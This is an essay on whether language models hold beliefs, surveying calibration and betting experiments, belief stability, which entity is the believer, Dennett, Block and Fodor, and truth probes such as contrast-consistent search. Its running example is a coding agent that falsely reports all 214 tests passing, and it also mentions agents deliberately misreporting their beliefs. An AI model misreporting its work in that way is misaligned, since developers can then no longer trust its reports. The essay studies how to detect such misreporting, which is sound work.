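One way to fix the scale is to offer bets on events with known chances, like the box of tickets in the previous section. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, began with a bet of this kind. They told seven models that a betting market put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 25% or 75%, and asked how much of $100 to bet and on which side to maximise expected winnings. Five bet optimally. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were small models.

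The researchers then tested the models on real questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured each model's confidence that an event would happen. Separately, they showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side its own confidence favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and both GPT models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, chose the opposite side more often than not.

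It is hard to explain the reversed bets as reasonable updating on the market's probability. A forecaster who moves only part of the way towards the market should bet less, but on the same side. For example, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and sees the market at 50% might come down to 65%, which is still above the market. The bets weren't random either, because when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, the models' choices of side had a correlation of about 0.9 with their earlier ones. The models seem to have based their bets on something other than the confidence they had reported.

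In two further experiments, the mismatch was smaller. Models with access to a search tool used it somewhat more often when they were less confident of an answer to a trivia question, though some combinations of model and confidence measure showed almost no relationship. When users told models that an answer was wrong, the models were somewhat more likely to stick to it if they had been confident in it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the small models.

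A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Good calibration didn't guarantee that a model would act consistently, and the average correlation between the two across the experiments was only 0.17.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that they should have declined at that level of confidence. The developer's method of raising the penalty for a false report could fail for the same reason. An agent that reports success whatever the penalty will look almost certain that the tests pass.

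These findings and Smolin and Wilder's could both be true, even of the same model, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose some bets are worth taking at a degree of belief of 0.33, but a model always accepts them only at 0.5 or above. In Smolin and Wilder's main test, this higher threshold just changes α*ⱼ* for the bets, and the predictions are as accurate as before. By Pal and colleagues' standard, the model bets wrongly whenever its degree of belief is between 0.33 and 0.5.

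The studies also used different models and tasks. Pal and colleagues tested older models, which had to combine their own forecasts with a market's. Smolin and Wilder put everything in the prompt and had the models reason before each answer. They found large differences between weak and strong models on identical tasks, so I expect newer models would also do better on Pal and colleagues' bets. Only repeating that experiment with newer models would show whether they do.

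### Do the stated probabilities leave anything out?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested stated beliefs without assuming anything about what a model wants. They used four medical tasks with 200 patients each, and asked the model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

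Their first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If the 30% reflects all that information, the two groups should contain the same proportion of ill people. If 20 of the 40 are actually ill but only 10 of the 60 are, the model's decisions used information that its probabilities left out. The probabilities would still be perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill.

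All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed by small margins. Adding their decisions to their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. They add that passing both tests doesn't rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent is deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

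They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model puts the chance that a patient smokes at 0.4, and the chance of disease at 0.3 for a smoker and 0.1 for a non-smoker, then its estimate for a patient whose smoking status is unknown should be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. The models whose decisions best matched their stated beliefs didn't necessarily follow the rule more closely, so acting on a belief and having beliefs that obey the laws of probability seem to be separate abilities.

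Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examined how models change their probabilities when they get new evidence. Bayes' theorem states how much evidence should change a credence. Some of the models' updates were close to what the theorem requires, while others looked more like a learned rule of thumb, depending on how the researchers had the models take in the evidence. Yet the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places, so reasoning from it exactly makes the results worse. An interpreter then has to choose between ascribing beliefs that make the model consistent and ascribing beliefs that make it right, a choice that Davidson's principle of charity left open.

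### Beliefs that give way under pressure

Two beliefs can be equally strong and still differ in how easily new information changes them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but whose belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

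Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief *P* as the share of other statements *x*, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above the model's threshold for belief. If there are 100 such statements and the probability stays above the threshold for 88 of them, the stability is 0.88. They estimated the probabilities with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, in this case whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither.

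Across 12 models, beliefs about where cities are had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for beliefs about the meanings of words and 0.71 for beliefs about medical treatments. How strongly a model held a belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. Under repeated challenges in conversation, less stable beliefs moved more on average than equally strong but more stable ones in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

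Different models also tended to have trouble with the same statements. This could be because the models organise what they know in similar ways, or because of something about the statements or the probes, which were of the same kind for every model.

One number per case was enough for Smolin and Wilder because they asked for immediate decisions. A single number may not predict what an agent will still believe after hours of work, as new files and error messages keep arriving. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates moved further from Bayes' theorem as a strategic interaction went on.

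### Which entity holds the belief?

Contradictory answers from two conversations with a language model are a sign of incoherence only if both come from the same believer, just as neither Anna nor Ben is inconsistent if she says it will rain and he says it won't. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities often broke basic rules of probability when the answers came from different conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. This would make sense if each conversation were with a different believer. But within a conversation, a model also has access to its earlier answers and may simply make the later ones fit.

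Smolin and Wilder tested the idea with a branching experiment. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about how likely the unknown fact was, without asking for a number. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then continued each one five times by asking for a probability. That gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation among the answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

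They then asked for all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different pieces about the same case. But the latter still predicted each other fairly well.

All the branches concern the same patient, so the patient can't explain the differences between them. This helps answer the doubt that *z* in the main experiment measures only how ill a patient looks on paper, and nothing about the language model. A branch's later outputs might still merely follow its reasoning text. An interpretationist needn't mind this, because people also rely on their notes, but a representationalist would want to know what happens inside the network when it processes the text.

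Branching may also explain part of what Yamin and colleagues found. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the two answers may have come from runs with slightly different views of the patient. The decision would then contain information missing from the stated probability, even if each run had reported exactly what it believed.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates that philosophers have proposed for the believer and adds two more. One obvious candidate is the model itself, meaning the network's structure and weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) because the model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. The computer hardware is also a poor candidate,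 because one conversation can move between servers in different states and one chip can process many conversations at once.

Chalmers therefore turns to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a company can switch a conversation to a different model halfway through, so he finally prefers what he calls a thread, which continues through the switch.

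Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) starts from interpretationism. Beckmann and Butlin describe this approach as looking for entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to. Goldstein and Lederman also ascribe beliefs and desires to instances rather than to the model as a whole. They think an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has whatever further goals the prompt gives it.

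Beckmann and Butlin argue against threads by considering what is lost when a conversation switches models. A model stores intermediate results for each word it processes and draws on them later. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line that rhymed with "grab it". Before Claude had written the first word of the line, a representation of "rabbit" became active inside the network, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If another model took over mid-line, it would receive the words but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models has two minds, one after the other.

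The believer could also be a character that the model plays. In a long conversation, users can draw some models out of their usual role as an assistant and into a character that claims to be conscious and seems to have quite different beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which this had happened to Qwen 3 32B and, without changing the text, shifted the stored states for the model's own earlier words slightly back towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the character depends partly on stored states and not just on the words of the conversation.

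Beckmann and Butlin think that a mind could be either the part of a conversation in which one character is active, or the machinery that produces that character in every conversation where it appears. On the second view, a single mind can believe in one conversation that an election took place and in another that it didn't, because two users have told it different things. They reply that this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times. But it means that to predict what a model will do, we have to know both the character and what it has read.

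A model can play a role without adopting the role's beliefs. If a user asks a model to play a doctor from 1800 who recommends bloodletting for a fever, we can usually predict its behaviour best by assuming that it knows bloodletting doesn't work and is playing a part. If the user says during the game that their own child has fallen ill, we would expect the model to drop the role and give modern advice. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that models' internal representations of what is true stay largely intact when they play historical figures. Training that turns a model broadly malicious changes those representations more.

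I don't think we have to ascribe every belief to the same thing. A model will treat Paris as the capital of France in nearly every conversation, so ascribing that belief to the model does little harm. But the model's weights contain nothing about whether the coding agent's change fixed the date bug. Only one conversation included that change and the two failures before it, so if anything believed that all 214 tests passed, it was that conversation or a character in it.

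The developer should therefore investigate by copying the original session up to just before the agent wrote its report, and continuing from there many times. Giving the same bug to a hundred new agents would show how often such agents make false reports, but each of them might reach a different view of its own fix. Beckmann and Butlin point out that when the same model processes the same transcript again, it recreates almost exactly the same internal states. The developer could then ask some of the copies how likely the tests are to pass, and offer others a bet on it. The copies shouldn't see the sentence "all tests pass", which they might defend just because it is already in the transcript.

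## If a model is best interpreted as believing something, does anything inside it represent that belief?

Suppose the developer copies the session many times and the copies all behave alike. They put the chance that the tests pass at about 95%, accept bets on it, and approve a release that depends on it. The best interpretation is that the agent believes the tests pass. It is tempting to conclude that the network contains a state with that content, but the argument needs two more premises:

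1. The best interpretation of the agent ascribes to it the belief that the tests pass.
2. If the best interpretation of a system ascribes a belief to it, the system has that belief.
3. If a system has a belief, it has an internal state with that content.
4. So the agent has an internal state with the content that the tests pass.

Interpretationists accept the step from interpretation to belief, but most of them reject the step from belief to an internal state. Representationalists accept the second step and reject the first. The argument needs both, and few philosophers accept both. Two well-known examples make it hard to avoid this dispute by claiming, as a general empirical rule, that only systems with the right internal states behave so coherently.

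### A chess program and its queen

In an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls hearing a chess program's designer criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But Dennett says nothing in the program was roughly equivalent to "I should get my queen out early".

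This could happen in a program that prefers positions in which its pieces can move to more squares. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. From h5 it could move to 13, a gain of 9, while a knight that comes out gains at most 3. The program will therefore tend to bring its queen out, although its only rule is about counting squares. A programmer couldn't remove the "belief" about the queen without also changing how the program uses its knights and bishops.

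Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system doesn't have to represent the rules it follows, only the things it is thinking about. A chess program, for example, represents where the pieces are. On this view, the program habitually brought its queen out early without thinking that it should.

Fodor's distinction helps with the coding agent. "It thinks it should always report success" could be like the remark about the queen, a good summary of a habit the agent learned in training. "It believes that all 214 tests pass" is more like a claim about where a piece is, so a representationalist would expect to find a state inside the agent that represents it.

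Dennett thinks that beliefs are real even when no internal state represents them. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he compares them to patterns in a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. But if the picture shows five black bars with white gaps, apart from nine stray dots, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits. If the colour of every dot is random, no method reliably gives a shorter description, and there is no pattern.

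For Dennett, a belief is a pattern of this kind in behaviour. Ascribing it lets us predict a great deal from a short description, though with some errors. The belief doesn't depend on any particular internal mechanism, just as the bars are in the picture whatever machine printed it. Dennett also allows that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

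### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it behaves like an intelligent person.

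Nobody could build this machine. If the judge typed ten messages and chose each from a million possibilities, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block argued that the machine is possible in principle, and that intelligence therefore can't consist only in sensible behaviour.

The same seems to be true of belief. Whenever someone asks the machine for the capital of France, it outputs "Paris", but it takes the answer from a different entry in each conversation. If a programmer changed one of these entries to "Rome", the others would stay the same. No single state makes the machine give the right answer every time.

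Interpretationists have several possible replies. Lederman and Mahowald argue that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that generated responses from simple stored patterns, would have no beliefs even if it fooled someone for an hour. They say that treating it as a look-up table would predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it. This argument works for ELIZA but less well for Block's machine, which makes no mistakes until its table runs out.

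An interpretationist could also accept that the machine has beliefs and say we are reluctant to agree because the machine is so strange. Or they could follow Lewis and interpret a system from all the physical facts about it, which would let them deny that the machine has beliefs because of how it works. Chalmers notes that approaches like Lewis's have gradually replaced those that rely only on behaviour. But an interpretation that already uses facts about a system's internals can't be independent evidence about those internals.

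Dennett replies that we shouldn't draw conclusions from a machine that couldn't exist. Any real system that converses well has to be much smaller than the table. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about 10¹² bits, so it can't contain a separate entry for each of 10⁶⁰ conversations. It must reuse the same parts across conversations. That is evidence of internal organisation, but the chess program was also compact, and it had no state that represented bringing the queen out early.

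Small networks can behave like a lookup table for a while. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe one that learned addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. At first it memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. Someone who tested it only on the training examples would have seen perfect scores before and after the change.

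### Hollow shells and poor substitutes

Haugeland sorted objections to thinking machines into two kinds. According to a "hollow shell" objection, a machine might act exactly as if it understood but still not understand, because it would lack some further ingredient. According to a "poor substitute" objection, the machine would never act that well. He compared these to doubting that a drink made from coal tar would be wine, however it tasted, and doubting that anyone could make it taste like wine.

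Block's argument is a hollow shell objection, since the machine behaves perfectly. Haugeland considers whether the missing ingredient might be consciousness or caring. He replies that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure that understanding requires it, or that a machine could never have it. He also argues that it would be hard to insist a robot was unfeeling if it acted ambitious, embarrassed and affectionate, and seemed hurt at being called unfeeling.

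Haugeland thought the poor substitute objection was much more likely to succeed. Computers in 1981 did well at tasks with a few well-defined considerations, such as games, and it was an open question whether everyday common sense was like that. The objection has since lost most of its force for work done in text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into parts, edit many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Smolin and Wilder also found that ascribing beliefs to the most capable models predicts their behaviour well.

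The rest of the objection is mostly a worry about stability. Murray Shanahan and others point out that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it harder to see the model as pursuing one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. One of their replies is that each conversation is a separate agent. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied answers, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes.

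They also give three reasons for doubt about coding agents. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and several stages of training and instruction may leave the agent with competing habits rather than a coherent set of desires. The first two aren't very worrying, since employees have beliefs about tasks that other people give them, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. Competing habits are a bigger problem, because the agent's reports could then fail to match the rest of its behavior. If training has taught the agent to end its work with good news, its report is weak evidence of what it believes.

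### Original and borrowed meaning

A model may also lack what Haugeland calls original intentionality. "Intentionality" is the philosophical term for being about something. The words in a book are about whales or taxes only because people use them that way, so their meaning is borrowed. A person's thoughts seem to have their meaning originally, without anyone assigning it. The objection is that a computer's symbols have only borrowed meaning, like the words in a book.

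Haugeland answers that, unless meaning is magical, whether a system has meaning of its own must depend on its structure and on how it is disposed to respond to its surroundings. A book does nothing about what is written in it, but a robot that acted on its opinions, defended them, and changed them when it met contrary evidence would seem to have opinions of its own.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model can respond to evidence in its context window, even though its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If the developer shows the coding agent the two failures and it goes back to work on the date code, the agent has done roughly what Haugeland's robot does.

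Lederman and Mahowald examine how far borrowed meaning could explain what language models write. If a page with a sentence mentioning Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. But if the wind blows sand into the shape of the same sentence, the marks mean nothing. A model's sentences could borrow their meaning in a more complicated way. The words come from text that people wrote, and the model puts them together intelligibly because that text was intelligible.

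New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't come from the training text if nobody there used the name for him.

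On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. If the model has that intention, the puzzle disappears. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that readers supply the meaning instead. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak a sound like "rain" on nights before it rains. We could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be speaking English.

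Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They argue that the outputs could have literal meanings only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They add that people can still learn from the outputs. Both arguments connect meaning with intentions, but Lederman and Mahowald treat the apparent meaning of "Marion Starlight" as some evidence that the model has intentions, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more confident that it has none. Anyone undecided about a model's intentions will find it hard to choose between the arguments.

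The meaning of an output is separate from the beliefs of whatever produced it. Someone who reads a French sentence aloud phonetically may produce a meaningful sentence without believing it or even understanding it. Likewise, the coding agent's report could mean that all the tests pass without expressing any belief of the agent's.

### Arguments from how the answers arise

Shanahan gives a different reason for caution in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When we ask a basic language model who first walked on the Moon, he says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The answer "Neil Armstrong" therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything about the Moon. Shanahan accepts "knows" and "believes" as convenient shorthand, and thinks the words fit better when a system can check its answers against the world. The coding agent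 could have done this by running the tests again.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) assess this kind of argument, which explains a model's answers by causes that don't involve a mind. They also assess the argument that models' behaviour looks intelligent on one task but breaks down on similar ones. They conclude that both are serious challenges, but neither rules out mental states in language models.

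A model's failure at a related task can show that its belief is narrower than it seemed, without showing that it has no belief. An alternative cause of the model's answer is strong evidence against a belief when it leaves nothing for the belief to explain, for example if the model has memorised the exact question and answer. But saying that a model predicts the next word doesn't explain how it does so. Keeping track of which tests failed would help a model predict the rest of a programmer's log, so training on prediction could produce states that track such facts.

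Grzankowski and colleagues argue that our everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to language models gives us some reason to think the models have them, provided that having a belief doesn't require much. They advise more caution about consciousness. Their argument supports inferring belief from interpretation, but only for an undemanding kind of belief, which a system could have without any internal state that corresponds to it.

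Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief or the details of the computation. They say that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing it implies believing it. They reply to many objections that models lack something necessary for thought, often by pointing to people who lack it too.

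Cappelen and Dever's argument depends heavily on the word "answer". In a loose sense, a speaking clock answers people who ask for the time, but hardly anyone thinks it knows the time. Cappelen and Dever deny that language models answer only in this loose sense, and the wide range of questions that models can answer is a good reason to treat them differently from clocks. But even if the agent does have beliefs, the developer can't learn from this argument what kind of internal state, if any, goes with those beliefs.

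### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests a way to set the dispute aside. He says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a genuine belief. The developer can say that the agent quasi-believes that the tests pass, and predict that it will approve the release, without taking a side on what belief is.

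The term "quasi-belief" doesn't help us choose between interpretations. If "careless" and "indifferent" fit the agent's behaviour equally well, it is just as unclear which quasi-beliefs the agent has as which beliefs it has. An agent can also have a quasi-belief without having an internal state with the same content, so the developer's conclusion no longer follows if we replace "believes" with "quasi-believes" in the argument.

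DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), objects to attributing either beliefs or quasi-beliefs to these models. He thinks interpretationism lets us ascribe mental states too freely. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to clean the flat, but this wouldn't describe what is actually happening. Explanations that use quasi-beliefs avoid that mistake, but he considers them "hollow" and thinks they may cause us to miss states peculiar to AI systems.

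DeVita proposes describing a model with diagrams that link a query, the information the model has and its output. To represent something like belief, he adds a number between 0 and 1 for the model's certainty. For the coding agent, the query might be whether all the tests pass, the information would include the session log, and the output might be "yes" with certainty 0.6.

This avoids the word "belief" but leaves out much of what the developer wants to know. The diagram doesn't show whether the 0.6 affects anything else the agent does, such as whether it runs the tests again. If it affects nothing else, the agent may just be producing a number that looks suitable. DeVita is right that a good prediction can give a false picture of a mechanism, but the remedy is to study the mechanism, and his diagram is not enough for that.

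### What to look for inside

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people ascribe to each other don't always match the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. People can share a belief while being in different internal states, or share an internal state while having different beliefs. Colours are related to light in a similar way. A lemon and a picture of it on a screen can look the same yellow while giving off different mixtures of light, and the same grey patch can look lighter against a dark background. Curry thinks interpretationism is a good account of the beliefs we ascribe, as long as we don't confuse them with the internal states.

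We can still learn something about the inside of the agent from its behaviour. If it reliably acts one way when the tests have failed and another way when they have passed, something inside it must differ between the two cases and affect what it does. But the same is true of Block's machine, which looks up different entries. Interpretation alone doesn't show that the agent uses the same internal state when it writes its report, accepts a bet and approves a release.

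Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. For a state that represents a test as failing, they would come to roughly this:

| Condition | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Information | The state usually occurs when the test has failed, and not when it has passed |
| Causal effect | Changing the state changes what the agent does |
| Reasoning | The state combines with others sensibly, for example to make the agent expect a delayed release |
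| Structure | Relations among such states match relations among the things they represent, such as larger and smaller numbers of failures |
| Selection | Training favoured the state because it helped to track failures |

They argue that language models meet all five conditions for at least some subjects. Part of their evidence is a small network whose activations track the pieces in the board game Othello. But that doesn't show that the coding agent had an internal state about these 214 tests. And a state that meets the conditions could be a goal or a supposition rather than a belief.

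Even a complete record of the network might not settle what a state is about. Suppose two copies of the agent work on separate copies of the project, in sessions with identical text. Their activations could be identical, but each agent's state would be about the tests in its own copy of the project. Chalmers notes that, on the most popular theories of content, an interpreter therefore has to know about a system's surroundings as well as its computations.

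Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether language models have beliefs if representationalism is true, because researchers can fully inspect a model's internals but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. For the coding agent, researchers would need to find an internal state that carries information about whether the tests pass, and then change it. If that one change made the agent withdraw its report, refuse the bet and run the tests again, there would be a good case that the state was its belief. If each of these needed a separate change, the agent would be more like Block's machine, even if attributing the belief to it had predicted its behaviour well.

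## Can measurements inside the network settle which belief a model has?

Researchers usually look for internal states of this kind with probes. To train a truth probe, they collect a few thousand statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, which is one of the network's processing stages. They usually record them at the end of the statement, because by then the network has processed all of it. The probe receives only these numbers, not the text. The researchers adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, then test it on new statements.

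The simplest probes multiply each activation by a coefficient, add up the results and convert the total *t* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ᵗ*). Suppose there are only two activations, with coefficients 2 and −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a total of 2.5 and an output of 0.92, while activations of −1 and 0.4 give −2.4 and 0.08. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and the coefficients define a direction in the space of those activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

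A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about which statements are true, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a probe could probably recover the two test failures from the coding agent's activations even if the agent ignored those failures when it wrote its report.

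### Four standards for an internal belief

The same two philosophers later proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat all four as matters of degree:

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Try the probe on new, uncontroversial facts |
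| Coherence | The state follows logic and ignores wording | Compare "A is left of B" with "B is right of A" and with "A is not left of B" |
| Uniformity | The state works the same way across subjects | Train the probe on cities and try it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Change the state and see whether the model acts as if it had a false belief |

Accuracy has the same role here as Davidson's principle of charity. On Lewis's version, the standard would instead be whether the model believes what is reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein reject that standard because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. They also think true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, explain why a model succeeds.

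Uniformity across subjects is partly for the interpreter's convenience. A model could track truth in one way for cities and another for numbers, and still have beliefs in some sense. But we couldn't use a probe trained on cities to learn what that model believes about numbers or test results.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes using 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes performed impressively, which looked like good evidence of both accuracy and uniformity.

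Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and their probes classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but these probes classified only 53–60% of the negated scientific statements correctly. The original probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

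### Looking for consistency instead of truth

All these probes needed labels, so researchers could train them only on facts that people already knew. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for something in the activations that behaves the way the probabilities of a statement and its negation should.

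They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the activations for every "Yes" text they subtracted the average for all the "Yes" texts, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't just detect the last word. They then looked for a probe that made the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs. If *p* is the probe's output for "Yes" and *q* its output for "No", the terms are:

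- consistency: [*p* − (1 − *q*)]²
- confidence: [the smaller of *p* and *q*]²

The consistency term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by assigning 0.5 to everything.

| *p* | *q* | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
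| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The confidence term adds 0.16 to the loss when the probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4, but almost nothing when it outputs 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, whatever the model's own degree of belief. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, this means the outputs can't be the model's credences.

The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues took the answers from the models' own outputs. When they started the prompt with wrong answers to other questions, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's stayed above 80%. The method seemed to pick up what the model knew rather than what it said.

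However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is only one of many features that minimise the two terms. Take any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters, and call its value *h*. Now consider a probe with *p* = *h* and *q* = 1 − *h*:

- consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0
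- confidence: one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0, so the smaller of them squared is 0

The total is 0, the lowest possible, although the probe only detects whether the number of letters is odd. After correcting a slight bias in the formula, Farquhar and colleagues also showed that someone could reverse any probe's answers to any chosen questions without changing its score.

The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected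 whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann had a similar problem with pairs of plain sentences. Their probes scored well on the two terms but were right only 50–57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to detect "not".

The principle of charity has the same difficulty if it requires only coherence. The laws of logic and probability hold for what is true, but also for what is true in a consistent story where the earth is flat. More consistency conditions, for example about "and" and "or", would rule out the odd number of letters but not the story. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many sets of beliefs like this, because keeping track of what different political groups or famous people think helps predict text.

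The two terms can't even distinguish truth from falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, the second time with true and false swapped, and kept the better result. Similarly, an observer who considered only how well an explanation fit the moves couldn't tell whether Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player wanted to win or lose. Davidson avoided this problem by requiring that a speaker's beliefs also be mostly true. Applying that requirement to a probe means using labelled facts again.

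### Directions of truth

Better labelled data solved much of the problem with "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included negated versions. They found a direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

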